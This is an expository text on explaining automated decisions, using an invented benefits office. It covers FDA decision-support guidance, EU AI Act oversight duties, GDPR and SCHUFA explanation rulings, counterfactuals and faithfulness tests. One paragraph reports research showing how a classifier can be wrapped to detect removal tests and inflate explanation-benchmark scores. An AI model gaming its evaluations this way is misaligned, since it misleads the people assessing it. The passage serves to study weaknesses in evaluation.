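The same study illustrates the weakness of outside assessment. Its demonstration did not cover the fourth criterion, usefulness, which is the closest to sufficiency. Testing usefulness usually means watching people do the task. An assessor who works from documents and test images can certify a great deal without learning whether the explanations help anyone decide better.

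### Independent review in US medical software law

Under US law, whether some software counts as a medical device depends partly on the quality of its explanations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

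The agency's current interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026. The FDA reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, reproduces that text. To meet the independent-review condition, the FDA recommends that developers do the following:

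- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- identify the inputs, why they are relevant and what quality of data the software needs;
- describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
- show the facts about the particular patient that bear on the recommendation, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

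The most useful information should come first, with further detail available, and the FDA adds that some developers may need to run usability tests.

One of the FDA's examples of failure resembles the flagged claim. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The professional has the time and training to assess the evidence, but she can't review the basis for the suggestions. The developer hasn't adequately disclosed which information from the patient's record the program considers, and gives no details on whether the development and validation data were independent or which variables influenced the suggestions. The Bellmoor paragraph does better on the variables, since it names the wages and the change of address, but it gives the caseworker no information on the other two points.

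A lack of time can make independent review impossible. The FDA doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the independent review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The rule concerns medical emergencies, but the reasoning applies equally to a caseworker with five minutes per file.

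Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device, however good its explanation. The FDA's examples include an insulin-dose calculator for people with diabetes. The agency chooses not to enforce device requirements for some lower-risk software, but explaining the output well to a patient does not exempt a developer from them. The law relies on licensed professionals, but not patients, to check recommendations. This is a crude way to sort people, since a nurse may know little about validation datasets and someone who has managed her own diabetes for twenty years may know a lot about insulin. Still, a regulator can verify a licence much more easily than a person's understanding.

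The 2026 revision left most of this structure in place. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the revision puts more emphasis on usability and is more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version had required a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers only one option, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington notes that the agency doesn't define how a developer should determine that only one option is appropriate. The FDA also announced no new policy for patient-facing tools and said almost nothing about AI.

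The FDA has since asked separately for views on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI, in a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026 (FDA, 2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the paper's idea of rating a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The benefits system would score low on independence, because a caseworker makes the decision, and high on the seriousness of errors.

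Under the independent-review condition, the health professional judges the recommendation, not the explanation, using whatever material the developer has given her. The developer is the first to decide whether that material is sufficient, because software outside the device definition needs no FDA clearance before sale, though the FDA may later disagree with that decision.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

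The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The Act's strictest general requirements apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including helping public authorities grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. If the invented office were in the EU, that list would cover its system.

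Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities, limitations and accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain the output. The office receives this information as the deployer, while the claimant's own rights come from other provisions.

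*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that this human oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, record keeping and accuracy, are applied. Because the provider only has to enable oversight, it could comply with Article 14 and the caseworker could still follow every flag. A person can be aware of automation bias without resisting it.

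Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The record matcher also identifies people, but it doesn't use biometric data, so the rule doesn't cover it. The office could still adopt the same check for claims where a stop depends on a match.

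*Article 26*, from the same European Commission text, sets out the deployer's duties. The office must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months in most cases. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed creates a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is easy to neglect. If a caseworker has to justify to her manager every flag she rejects but none she accepts, she has less authority in practice than her formal role gives her.

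None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, which include medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public authority that installs a system in early 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than three years before these duties apply. The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and unfinished national assessment arrangements.

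Even once the articles apply, no outsider will routinely approve the office's explanations in advance. For benefits systems, the provider checks its own compliance. Biometrics is the only Annex III category in the new regulation's list of specialisms for outside assessment bodies. Market surveillance authorities can intervene later, but Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't require anyone to decide whether a particular explanation is sufficient for a particular decision, so the office has to arrange that itself.

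### A division of responsibility for the benefits office

No candidate can judge everything, so the office should assign each question to whoever can answer it. The following arrangement is one way to do this, and it goes further than the AI Act requires.

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| How much worse is a wrongful stop than an overpayment? | A senior official, who publishes the figure after consulting claimants' advisers |
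| What must every explanation contain? | The supplier of each component drafts a list, and an outside assessor adds what is missing |
| Is the explanation true of the system? | The outside assessor, with access to the components |
| Can caseworkers use it to decide? | Caseworkers, in a test that the office runs |
| Can claimants find something specific to dispute? | Claimants and their advisers, in a separate test |
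| May the office use it when stopping payments? | A named official who did not buy the system |
| Should this payment stop? | The caseworker |

The official in the sixth row can refuse an explanation that passed every check. But she can't approve one that the assessor found false or that caseworkers couldn't use, because good results on one question don't make up for failure on another.

For the Bellmoor paragraph, the matcher's supplier would list which details matched, which conflicted and which were unavailable. The assessor would then discover that the language model receives only the risk model's three largest contributions, so it has no information about the match to include. Caseworkers might have liked the paragraph and never mentioned the omission. The official would reject the paragraph as a basis for stopping payments but could approve it as a basis for writing to the claimant.

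The caseworker can still reject any flag after an approval and record why. The official reviews those records because repeated objections to the same kind of match may reveal a fault that the assessor missed.

The assessor examines how the system generates explanations and a sample of the results, so a small office doesn't need to hire one for every paragraph its software produces, which it couldn't afford. Several offices with the same software could also split the cost. Deadlock is a more serious worry than cost, since an arrangement with this many vetoes may approve nothing for months. In the meantime, the office can keep paying, write to the claimant and wait for her payslip.

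## What the law requires for people subject to automated decisions

The benefits office can delay its decision about the Bellmoor wages until a payslip arrives. But once it stops the payment, the claimant has to decide what to do without access to the system, and probably before an appeal deadline. European law gives her rights to an explanation that are separate from the duties the provider and deployer have towards caseworkers.

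### Four uses of an explanation

The claimant first has to understand that the office stopped her housing benefit because it believes she has undeclared wages. To spot an error, she has to see the facts the system used, including the employer's name. To contest the decision, she also has to connect the error to the outcome, because a mistake that made no difference is a weak reason to reverse the decision. If the decision was right, she may want to know what to change so that the payments resume.

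Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the last two uses. They define contestability as providing enough information for a person to have a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Recourse is information about what she could change to get a better decision next time. In their example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. This helps her plan but gives her no grounds to object. If the system had overlooked an internship on her CV, the same advice would lead her to do another one.

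They distinguish both from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Experts can check a model's reliability for the public, and the burden of showing that it is reliable falls on developers and the authorities that use it. Contestability requires the affected person to find the error in her own case.

### The refused phone contract

The leading European ruling on these rights is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The case began when a phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

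CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to comply. The company challenged the order in court, citing a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK nothing about its method except that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then declined to do so, saying the company had already done enough, although the company had sent nothing further.

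CK then went to court herself to have the ruling enforced, and a Viennese court had to decide exactly what information the company owed her. The court appointed an expert, who listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the other information. She had good reason to check it, because the information the company had already given her showed very good credit standing, yet she had lost a €10 contract because of her actual profile. The Viennese court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

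#### What counts as meaningful

The CJEU first considered the word "meaningful" in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Some language versions use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant", others one closer to "significant", and the English and German words can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information, which is to help people exercise their rights under Article 22(3) to express their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it. They can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) contains a genuine right to an explanation.

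The explanation has to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" amounts to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it does not explain why CK was refused if the company reached the result in some other way. The Court held that the company would have to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the result of the actual profiling.

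The Court held that the person has to be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither an algorithm or other complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, and the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Viennese court could accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not make it a general rule.

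The Viennese court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation is true, since otherwise a company could supply a false one and nobody would know. The right of access to personal data, in the opening words of Article 15(1), lets her check whether the data are correct, but the Court set no comparable standard for checking the company's account of how it used them.

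#### Who weighs a trade secret

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because a member state can't decide the outcome of a case-by-case assessment in advance.

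The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which could matter more to the benefits claimant than any trade secret. If the record matcher linked her to another woman with the same name, that woman's payroll record is the best evidence of the mistake. The office couldn't simply hand that record over, but an authority or a court could look at both women's records and decide what to disclose.

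NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, objects that the role professional intermediaries could play in auditing the algorithm and supporting litigation has been neglected. The objection is fair, because a formula that is useless to CK may be very useful to a consumer organisation with a statistician. The Court's reasoning doesn't prevent a company from providing both a readable explanation and the technical detail, but the ruling requires only the readable explanation.

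The commentary also notes that CK probably faced two automated decisions: the calculation of her score, and the refusal, which arguably followed from a minimum score that the operator had set. Only the calculation was before the Court, so someone in CK's position could receive a perfect explanation of her score and still not know how far she was from getting the phone.

### The SCHUFA judgments

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied the Luxembourg ruling on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the court's reasoning was much less favourable to it than the result. The BGH sent the cases back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the legal reasoning in the four written judgments is almost word for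 word identical, though the letters, scores and banks differ.

According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's account of the first case, SCHUFA sent the claimant a table in October 2023 of every score it had passed to its customers in the previous twelve months. The table included a rating for each type of data, such as earlier payment problems or the length of his credit history. The letter also gave a "base score" of 20.22%. For enquiries from the same bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain why it varied.

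#### Why SCHUFA won

The right to an explanation depends on three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The BGH found the first two satisfied, because calculating the score is a decision even before SCHUFA sends it to anyone. On the third, it held that a score affects someone significantly only if a third party relies on it decisively when concluding, performing or ending a contract. It rejected the Dresden court's view that it was irrelevant whether the score had actually harmed the claimant, and that court must now examine whether a third party relied on the score in this way.

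The right may not cover the base score, which is the number people see most prominently. SCHUFA says it calculates this score only to inform the person concerned and never passes it on. If that's true, SCHUFA doesn't have to explain the score to them.

Consumers struggle to prove that a bank relied on a score because they can't see the bank's procedures. OLG Nürnberg (2025), a decision by the appeal court in Nuremberg, put the burden of proof on the consumer. It didn't require the credit bureau to help, since the bureau can't see how the companies that use its scores decide either. The BGH rejected the stricter standards of six appeal courts, including Nuremberg's. According to Pfitzer, a consumer now has to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable contract decision came at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA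 has to cast doubt on that.

SCHUFA's side argued that German banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness for themselves. The BGH answered that this duty is no evidence of how much weight the score carries in practice. The benefits office's rules may well require caseworkers to examine every flagged claim independently, but by the same reasoning, that doesn't establish that they do.

#### What SCHUFA would have to explain

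Where a score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain the criteria behind its ratings for types of data and how it weighs those types against each other. A list of data types with ratings between "++" and "–", like the 2023 letter, isn't enough. SCHUFA also has to explain obvious oddities, such as widely differing scores. The BGH, following the CJEU, didn't require a formula or an account of each step. It rejected the general claim that such explanations would reveal a trade secret, and added that even a real trade secret isn't absolutely protected.

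There are two limits. The BGH found it too vague to ask for the criteria that influence a score "most strongly" or for the score's "informative value", so the claimants have to reword those parts of their requests. And the GDPR gives no right to information about whether a scoring model is scientifically sound. This matches Huang and Grote's division of labour, where experts vouch for the model and individuals contest the decisions about them. But it puts a consumer at a disadvantage if her complaint is that the model itself is poor.

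Before these judgments, SCHUFA had revealed little about its method. According to LG Bayreuth (2025), a judgment by a regional court in Bavaria, courts had treated the algorithms and weights as trade secrets, and SCHUFA withheld them even from people who asked under the GDPR. People knew only general points, such as that payment defaults and frequent changes of address lower a score. An administrative court in Wiesbaden heard the case of a consumer who had a score of 85.96% and was refused a loan. The court found that SCHUFA had not explained the factors and weights behind the score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. To most people, 85.96% looks like a good score, so the number alone would have made the refusal harder to understand.

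Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption in favour of consumers but calls the rest of the outcome a fatal choice of direction. People get the fuller explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. In Hubrig's view, this turns a right to control information about oneself into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. Under the BGH's ruling, people who suspect an error can still inspect their stored data before they apply for anything, but they can't find out how much the error would count against them. That makes it hard to know which errors are worth correcting.

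The BGH ruled on letters from 2023, and SCHUFA's score and the law have since changed. SCHUFA has been moving to a new score with twelve criteria since spring 2026, and a new scoring rule, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, came into force on 20 November. In a position paper on a draft of that rule, Germany's digital industry association argued that it would not create legal certainty and objected to a ban without exceptions on using address data (Bitkom, 2026). The Dresden court will still have to decide the four cases under the GDPR as the BGH interprets it.

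### Four rights compared

Which right a person has depends on what kind of decision it was and how much of it a machine made.

| Right | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer decides on the basis of a listed high-risk system's output, with similar effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
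| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8)(a) | A creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| US adverse-action notice | A lender refuses credit, with or without automation | The specific main reasons |

The GDPR condition is the hardest to meet. In VwGH (2026), Austria's highest administrative court confirmed that there is no right under Article 15(1)(h) without an automated decision in the sense of Article 22. An automated result can qualify if it plays a decisive role in what someone else decides. The more carefully the caseworker examines the file, therefore, the weaker the benefits claimant's right to an explanation under the GDPR becomes. If the caseworker approves every flag without thinking, the claimant has a good argument that the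 decision was automated, but she would have to prove it. She couldn't count on the BGH's presumption, because the court developed it for credit bureaus and their customers.

Article 86 of the AI Act fills much of this gap because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that legislators added it late in the drafting, which is why many papers on explainability ignore it. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Its wording could support a helpful explanation or a useless one. For example, "A risk score flagged your claim and a caseworker reviewed it" describes the system's role quite accurately but doesn't tell the claimant what she could dispute. She would learn about Bellmoor Cleaning only if the employer's name counts as a main element of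 the decision, which it should, because she needs it to dispute anything.

Górski argues that Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive applies to consumer credit instead of Article 86. The directive's condition is easier to meet than the GDPR's because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt national rules. Germany missed the deadline, and a parliamentary committee was still reporting on the bill in April 2026 (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

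US law requires less explanation but is easier to use. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she didn't reach the required score. But it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may list "length of residence" without adding whether it was too short. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and to tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. CK would have learned much less about the logic of her score from such a notice than the CJEU says she is owed, but she would have known within weeks where to look for an error. In Austria, she was still in court years later.

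### What a counterfactual can hide

The CJEU's suggestion that a counterfactual might be enough reflects a common view among researchers. Huang and Grote note that a counterfactual takes few resources to produce and works with any model without examining its internals. It also suits non-experts, since children learn to reason about what might have happened differently between the ages of five and twelve. The researchers who popularised the method also expected it to help people contest decisions.

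Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactuals will help people contest decisions. They argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation, and that the information someone needs to contest a decision is often too complex for a counterfactual or of a kind it cannot express.

An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the risk model gives every claim 22 points, adds 30 for undeclared wages and 12 for a recent change of address, and flags a claim at 60. The claimant's score is 64. Without the wages it would be 34, and without the move it would be 52, so either change would have prevented the flag. Programs that generate counterfactuals usually look for the version of the case that is most similar to the original and has a different result. If the program treats a change of address as a smaller alteration than several hundred euros of wages,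 it will report:

> Your claim would not have been flagged if you had not recently moved.

This is true of the model, and the claimant did move, so she finds nothing to dispute and never hears about the wages that belong to someone else. Whether she can discover the error therefore depends on the choice of similarity measure, and Huang and Grote note that it is contentious whether anyone can define such a measure sensibly.

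Errors in computation are even harder to detect. Suppose the claimant is paid every four weeks and the system treats each payment as a month's wages. She might learn from a counterfactual explanation that a slightly lower income would have kept her below the threshold. The explanation would accurately describe what the system did, but it would give her no reason to suspect that the calculation was wrong.

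A copy of the data works better for finding errors in the data. If the claimant receives a list of everything the system recorded about her, she will notice Bellmoor Cleaning immediately, regardless of how the program measures similarity. The CJEU treats access to the data and the explanation of the logic as separate parts of Article 15, so a deployer that provides only the explanation leaves out the part a non-expert is best able to check.

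### Letting people ask again

As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting the affected person choose the counterfactuals. She could query the model a limited number of times, changing the facts to see what the result would have been.

With the list of data, the claimant would first remove the Bellmoor wages. The flag would disappear, so she would know that the error was decisive and have a basis for demanding that the office revoke its decision. If the score stayed above 60 instead, she would know to look for something else as well. The person paid every four weeks could enter the same annual earnings as twelve monthly payments. If that changed the result, the fault must be in the calculation, because her earnings are the same.

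This seems to be an improvement on a single counterfactual chosen by the office, but it has drawbacks. Someone who is hiding a second job could use the queries to find out how much she can earn without triggering a flag, which is one reason to limit the number of queries. The limit means each query has to be chosen well, and a person who has just lost her housing benefit may struggle to do that. A welfare adviser who has seen fifty similar cases would use the same five queries much better. Queries to the risk model also can't show why the record matcher linked the claimant to the wrong payroll entry, only that the link mattered.

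### Reasons that would justify the decision

Górski's more basic objection is that even good technical explanations describe how a system arrived at a result, while a person who has been refused wants to know why the result is right under the rules. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone came to a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. We usually assess a judge's verdict by whether the written reasons hold up, not by what went through the judge's mind. Górski therefore reads the right to explanation broadly, as including a legal justification along with the technical account, and warns that transparency without that justification becomes a "regulatory fiction".

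A justification for stopping the payment would set out the rule that claimants must declare their wages, the evidence that this claimant received wages, and the conclusion that the office overpaid her. She could dispute any of these steps, for example by arguing that the wages aren't hers or that the rules disregard earnings of that kind. A list of attributions doesn't give her steps to dispute, because the fact that wages contributed 30 points is neither lawful nor unlawful.

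The technical explanation is still necessary, as one of Górski's examples shows. It might reveal that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal, or that the lender would have approved her at 50, which is the evidence she needs for a discrimination claim. A lender that only had to justify the refusal could give a plausible justification based on her income and leave out her age. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances, and she can't tell whether a lender did so unless she knows what information it used. The justification therefore has to be consistent with a faithful account of the system. If the reasons in the two differ, the difference is itself a ground for contesting the decision.

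Górski bases this case on legal analysis and experience with building such systems, and doesn't show that people who receive justifications contest bad decisions more successfully. Justifications may instead discourage people from contesting decisions. In an experiment with unfavourable court rulings, explaining the ruling raised people's trust in it and lowered their intention to appeal.

That result could be good or bad. A clear explanation can save months of effort for people who would have appealed only because they didn't understand a correct decision, but people with a strong case may also give up after reading a well-written explanation. In the earlier example, caseworkers stopped 30 payments, 25 on claims that were wrong and 5 on claims that were right. If a new explanation cuts challenges from ten to six, the four people who gave up may have recognised that the office had overpaid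 them, or they may be four of the five whose payments it wrongly stopped. The number of appeals is the same in both cases, so to tell which has happened, the office would have to investigate a sample of the stops that nobody contested.

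## Checking that an explanation is true of the system

The reasons given for stopping a payment have to match what the system did, so the outside assessor checks the Bellmoor paragraph against the system before any caseworker sees it. The assessor must be able to run altered claims through the system and compare the results, but doesn't need users for this check.

### Removing what the explanation cites

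If an explanation names the inputs that mattered, deleting them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, turned these two expectations into formulas. Here m(x) is the probability the model gives its original answer when it sees the whole input x, and r is the part of the input that the explanation cites:

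comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the cited inputs influenced the output. A sufficiency score near zero means those inputs are enough to reproduce the output, though some later papers reverse the sign of the sufficiency formula. "Sufficiency" is narrower here than in "sufficient explanation" because it concerns the model's output, not anyone's decision.

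The risk model's points (22 for every claim, 30 for undeclared wages, 12 for a recent move) can stand in for probabilities. Four possible explanations of this claim's 64 points would then score as follows:

| Facts cited | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and move | 22 | 42 | 64 | 0 |
| Wages | 34 | 30 | 52 | 12 |
| Move | 52 | 12 | 34 | 30 |
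| A rent increase, which the model ignores | 64 | 0 | 22 | 42 |

The rent increase might sound reasonable to a caseworker, but the test exposes it immediately.

Deleting almost any text affects a real model a little, so DeYoung and colleagues also measured the effect of deleting random words. On film reviews, random deletions lowered the model's confidence by 0.058 on average. Deleting the words picked out by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around one case, lowered it by 0.187. They also tested the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each word. These agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked as evidence, but deleting the words they picked out lowered confidence by only 0.129, so by this measure they were less faithful to the model than LIME was.

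#### Inputs that no real claim resembles

There is no obvious way to remove the wages from a claim. The assessor could leave the field blank, enter zero or enter an average. If the model was trained only on complete claims, the blank itself may lower the score even if the wages didn't matter. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that deletion scores for images vary greatly with the choice of replacement. The replacements that remove information most effectively also make the images unrealistic fastest.

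In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show that a developer could exploit this. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that detects whether a removal test has cut up the input. The program returns the classifier's usual answer for ordinary documents and whatever confidence earns the best score for cut-up ones. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any of the genuine methods had scored without the trick. The predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews did not change.

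*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several remedies. Researchers have retrained the model on data without the cited inputs, filled the gaps with estimated values, or regenerated the whole input. Hsia and colleagues object to retraining because the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining.

With benefits claims, the assessor can avoid much of the problem by using values from real claims. The assessor replaces the Bellmoor wages with the payroll record of a similar claimant who declared everything, instead of blanking them out, then repeats this with 20 such claimants and reports the range of results. For the baseline, the assessor replaces the same number of randomly chosen facts. Some of the resulting claims will still be odd, such as one that combines a full-time wage with a part-time contract, and the assessor should discard those.

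### Repeated runs and small changes

The risk model gives the same claim the same score every time, but the language model may word its paragraph differently each time and cite different facts. The assessor can generate the paragraph 30 times for one claim and count how often each fact appears. If the wages appear in all 30 and the move in 16, a caseworker has about an even chance of being told about the move.

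Karvonen and colleagues also sample 30 responses to each prompt. They count an edit to the prompt as changing a model's behaviour only if the rate of that behaviour changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changes by 15 or less. They filter out behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a minor rewording. An office that ran each version of a prompt only once could easily mistake such noise for an explanation.

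Small changes to the claim can also change the explanation. If the rent rises by one euro and the score stays at 64, but the paragraph now puts the move first, at least one of the two paragraphs gives the wrong emphasis.

An explanation can also stay the same when it should change. Lago and colleagues recommend testing for this by replacing a model's learned parameters with random values and generating the explanation again. If the explanation hasn't changed, it can't depend on what the model learned. The assessor could similarly swap the points in the risk model, so that the move adds 30 and the wages add 12. The score would still be 64, but the paragraph should now lead with the move. If it still leads with the wages, the language model is probably relying on general ideas about benefit fraud and not on the attribution it received.

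### When explanation methods disagree

Hsia and colleagues note that popular methods disagree substantially about which words in a text mattered. One of the methods may be wrong, but two correct methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose the office replaced its risk model with a simple rule:

flag = identity mismatch OR (payslip missing AND account undeclared)

A claim has all three faults. If the assessor deletes any one fault, the other two still trigger the flag, so by this method none of the faults matters. SHAP instead starts from a claim without faults and considers the six possible orders of adding the three. Adding the identity mismatch triggers the flag in four of these orders, adding the missing payslip in one, and adding the undeclared account in one, so their shares of the credit are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

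Both calculations are right, but deleting one fault shows only what it adds when the other two are present.

The removal formulas have the same problem. An explanation that cites only the identity mismatch has a perfect sufficiency score, since the mismatch alone triggers the flag. But its comprehensiveness score is zero, because the flag remains when the mismatch is removed, so an assessor who looked only at comprehensiveness would reject a true explanation.

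Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true of the system. Many methods, including SHAP and LIME, feed the model altered inputs, so they can make the same error if the model responds unusually to those inputs.

### Sufficient reasons

Formal logic gives a more exact account of what happened to the claimant with three faults. Let f be the system's decision, x her claim, and S some of the facts in it. S is a sufficient reason for the decision if

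f(z) = f(x) for every possible claim z that has the same values as x on S

A sufficient reason is a set of facts that fixes the output whatever the other facts are. It is minimal if removing any fact from it leaves a set that no longer fixes the output. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) includes minimality in the definition of a sufficient reason and uses "complete reason" for the formula that covers all the minimal ones.

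The claimant's flag has two minimal sufficient reasons. One is the identity mismatch, and the other is the missing payslip together with the undeclared account, which trigger the flag only in combination. If the office tells her only about the mismatch, she could spend two weeks proving who she is, and the system would flag her again because of the payslip and the account.

| What she corrects | Does the rule still flag her? |
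|---|---|
| Identity | Yes, for the payslip and the account |
| Payslip | Yes, for the identity mismatch |
| Payslip and account | Yes, for the identity mismatch |
| Identity and payslip | No |
| Identity and account | No |

The office's letter was true and would have passed the sufficiency test, but it misled her about what to do. She needed a contrastive reason, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines as a set of facts whose alteration changes the output. Here the set is identity plus one of the other two facts, because changing those breaks both sufficient reasons.

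Many programs look for the shortest reason, so this problem would occur regularly. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) distinguishes a minimum reason, which has the fewest facts, from a minimal one, from which no fact can be removed without making the reason insufficient. A search for the minimum would always report the identity mismatch to this claimant and never the other two faults. The office should disclose every minimal sufficient reason, or at least tell her that there are others. Listing them all is easy with three facts but may be impossible with hundreds, because the number of reasons can grow very quickly.

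#### Reasons that almost always hold

A strict sufficient reason can be too long to read. In an example from *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), every strict reason has to list 251 features. The usual remedy is to accept a reason that fixes the output with a probability of at least δ:

Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z has the same values as x on S ] ≥ δ

Setting δ to 1 restores the strict definition. Lowering it slightly, to 0.999999, can allow a reason arbitrarily shorter than the shortest strict one. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) gives "precision" as a common name for the probability that a reason holds.

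The result depends on how likely the other facts are assumed to be. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* draws them uniformly, so each fault is as likely to be present as absent. On that assumption, 75% of claims with a missing payslip are flagged. But suppose only 2% of real claims have an identity mismatch and 10% an undeclared account, independently of each other. Then about 12% of claims with a missing payslip are flagged. An office that used the uniform assumption could call the missing payslip a fairly good reason for the flag when it is a poor one.

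Precision is also hard to calculate. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* says it is unlikely that anyone can find such reasons exactly in practice, partly because adding a true fact can lower the probability. For example, "undeclared wages" may predict a flag better than "undeclared wages and a long record of punctual paperwork". A program therefore can't simply start with all the facts and drop them one by one until the probability gets too low. The assessor can still estimate the precision of a given reason by fixing its facts and sampling the rest from real claims.

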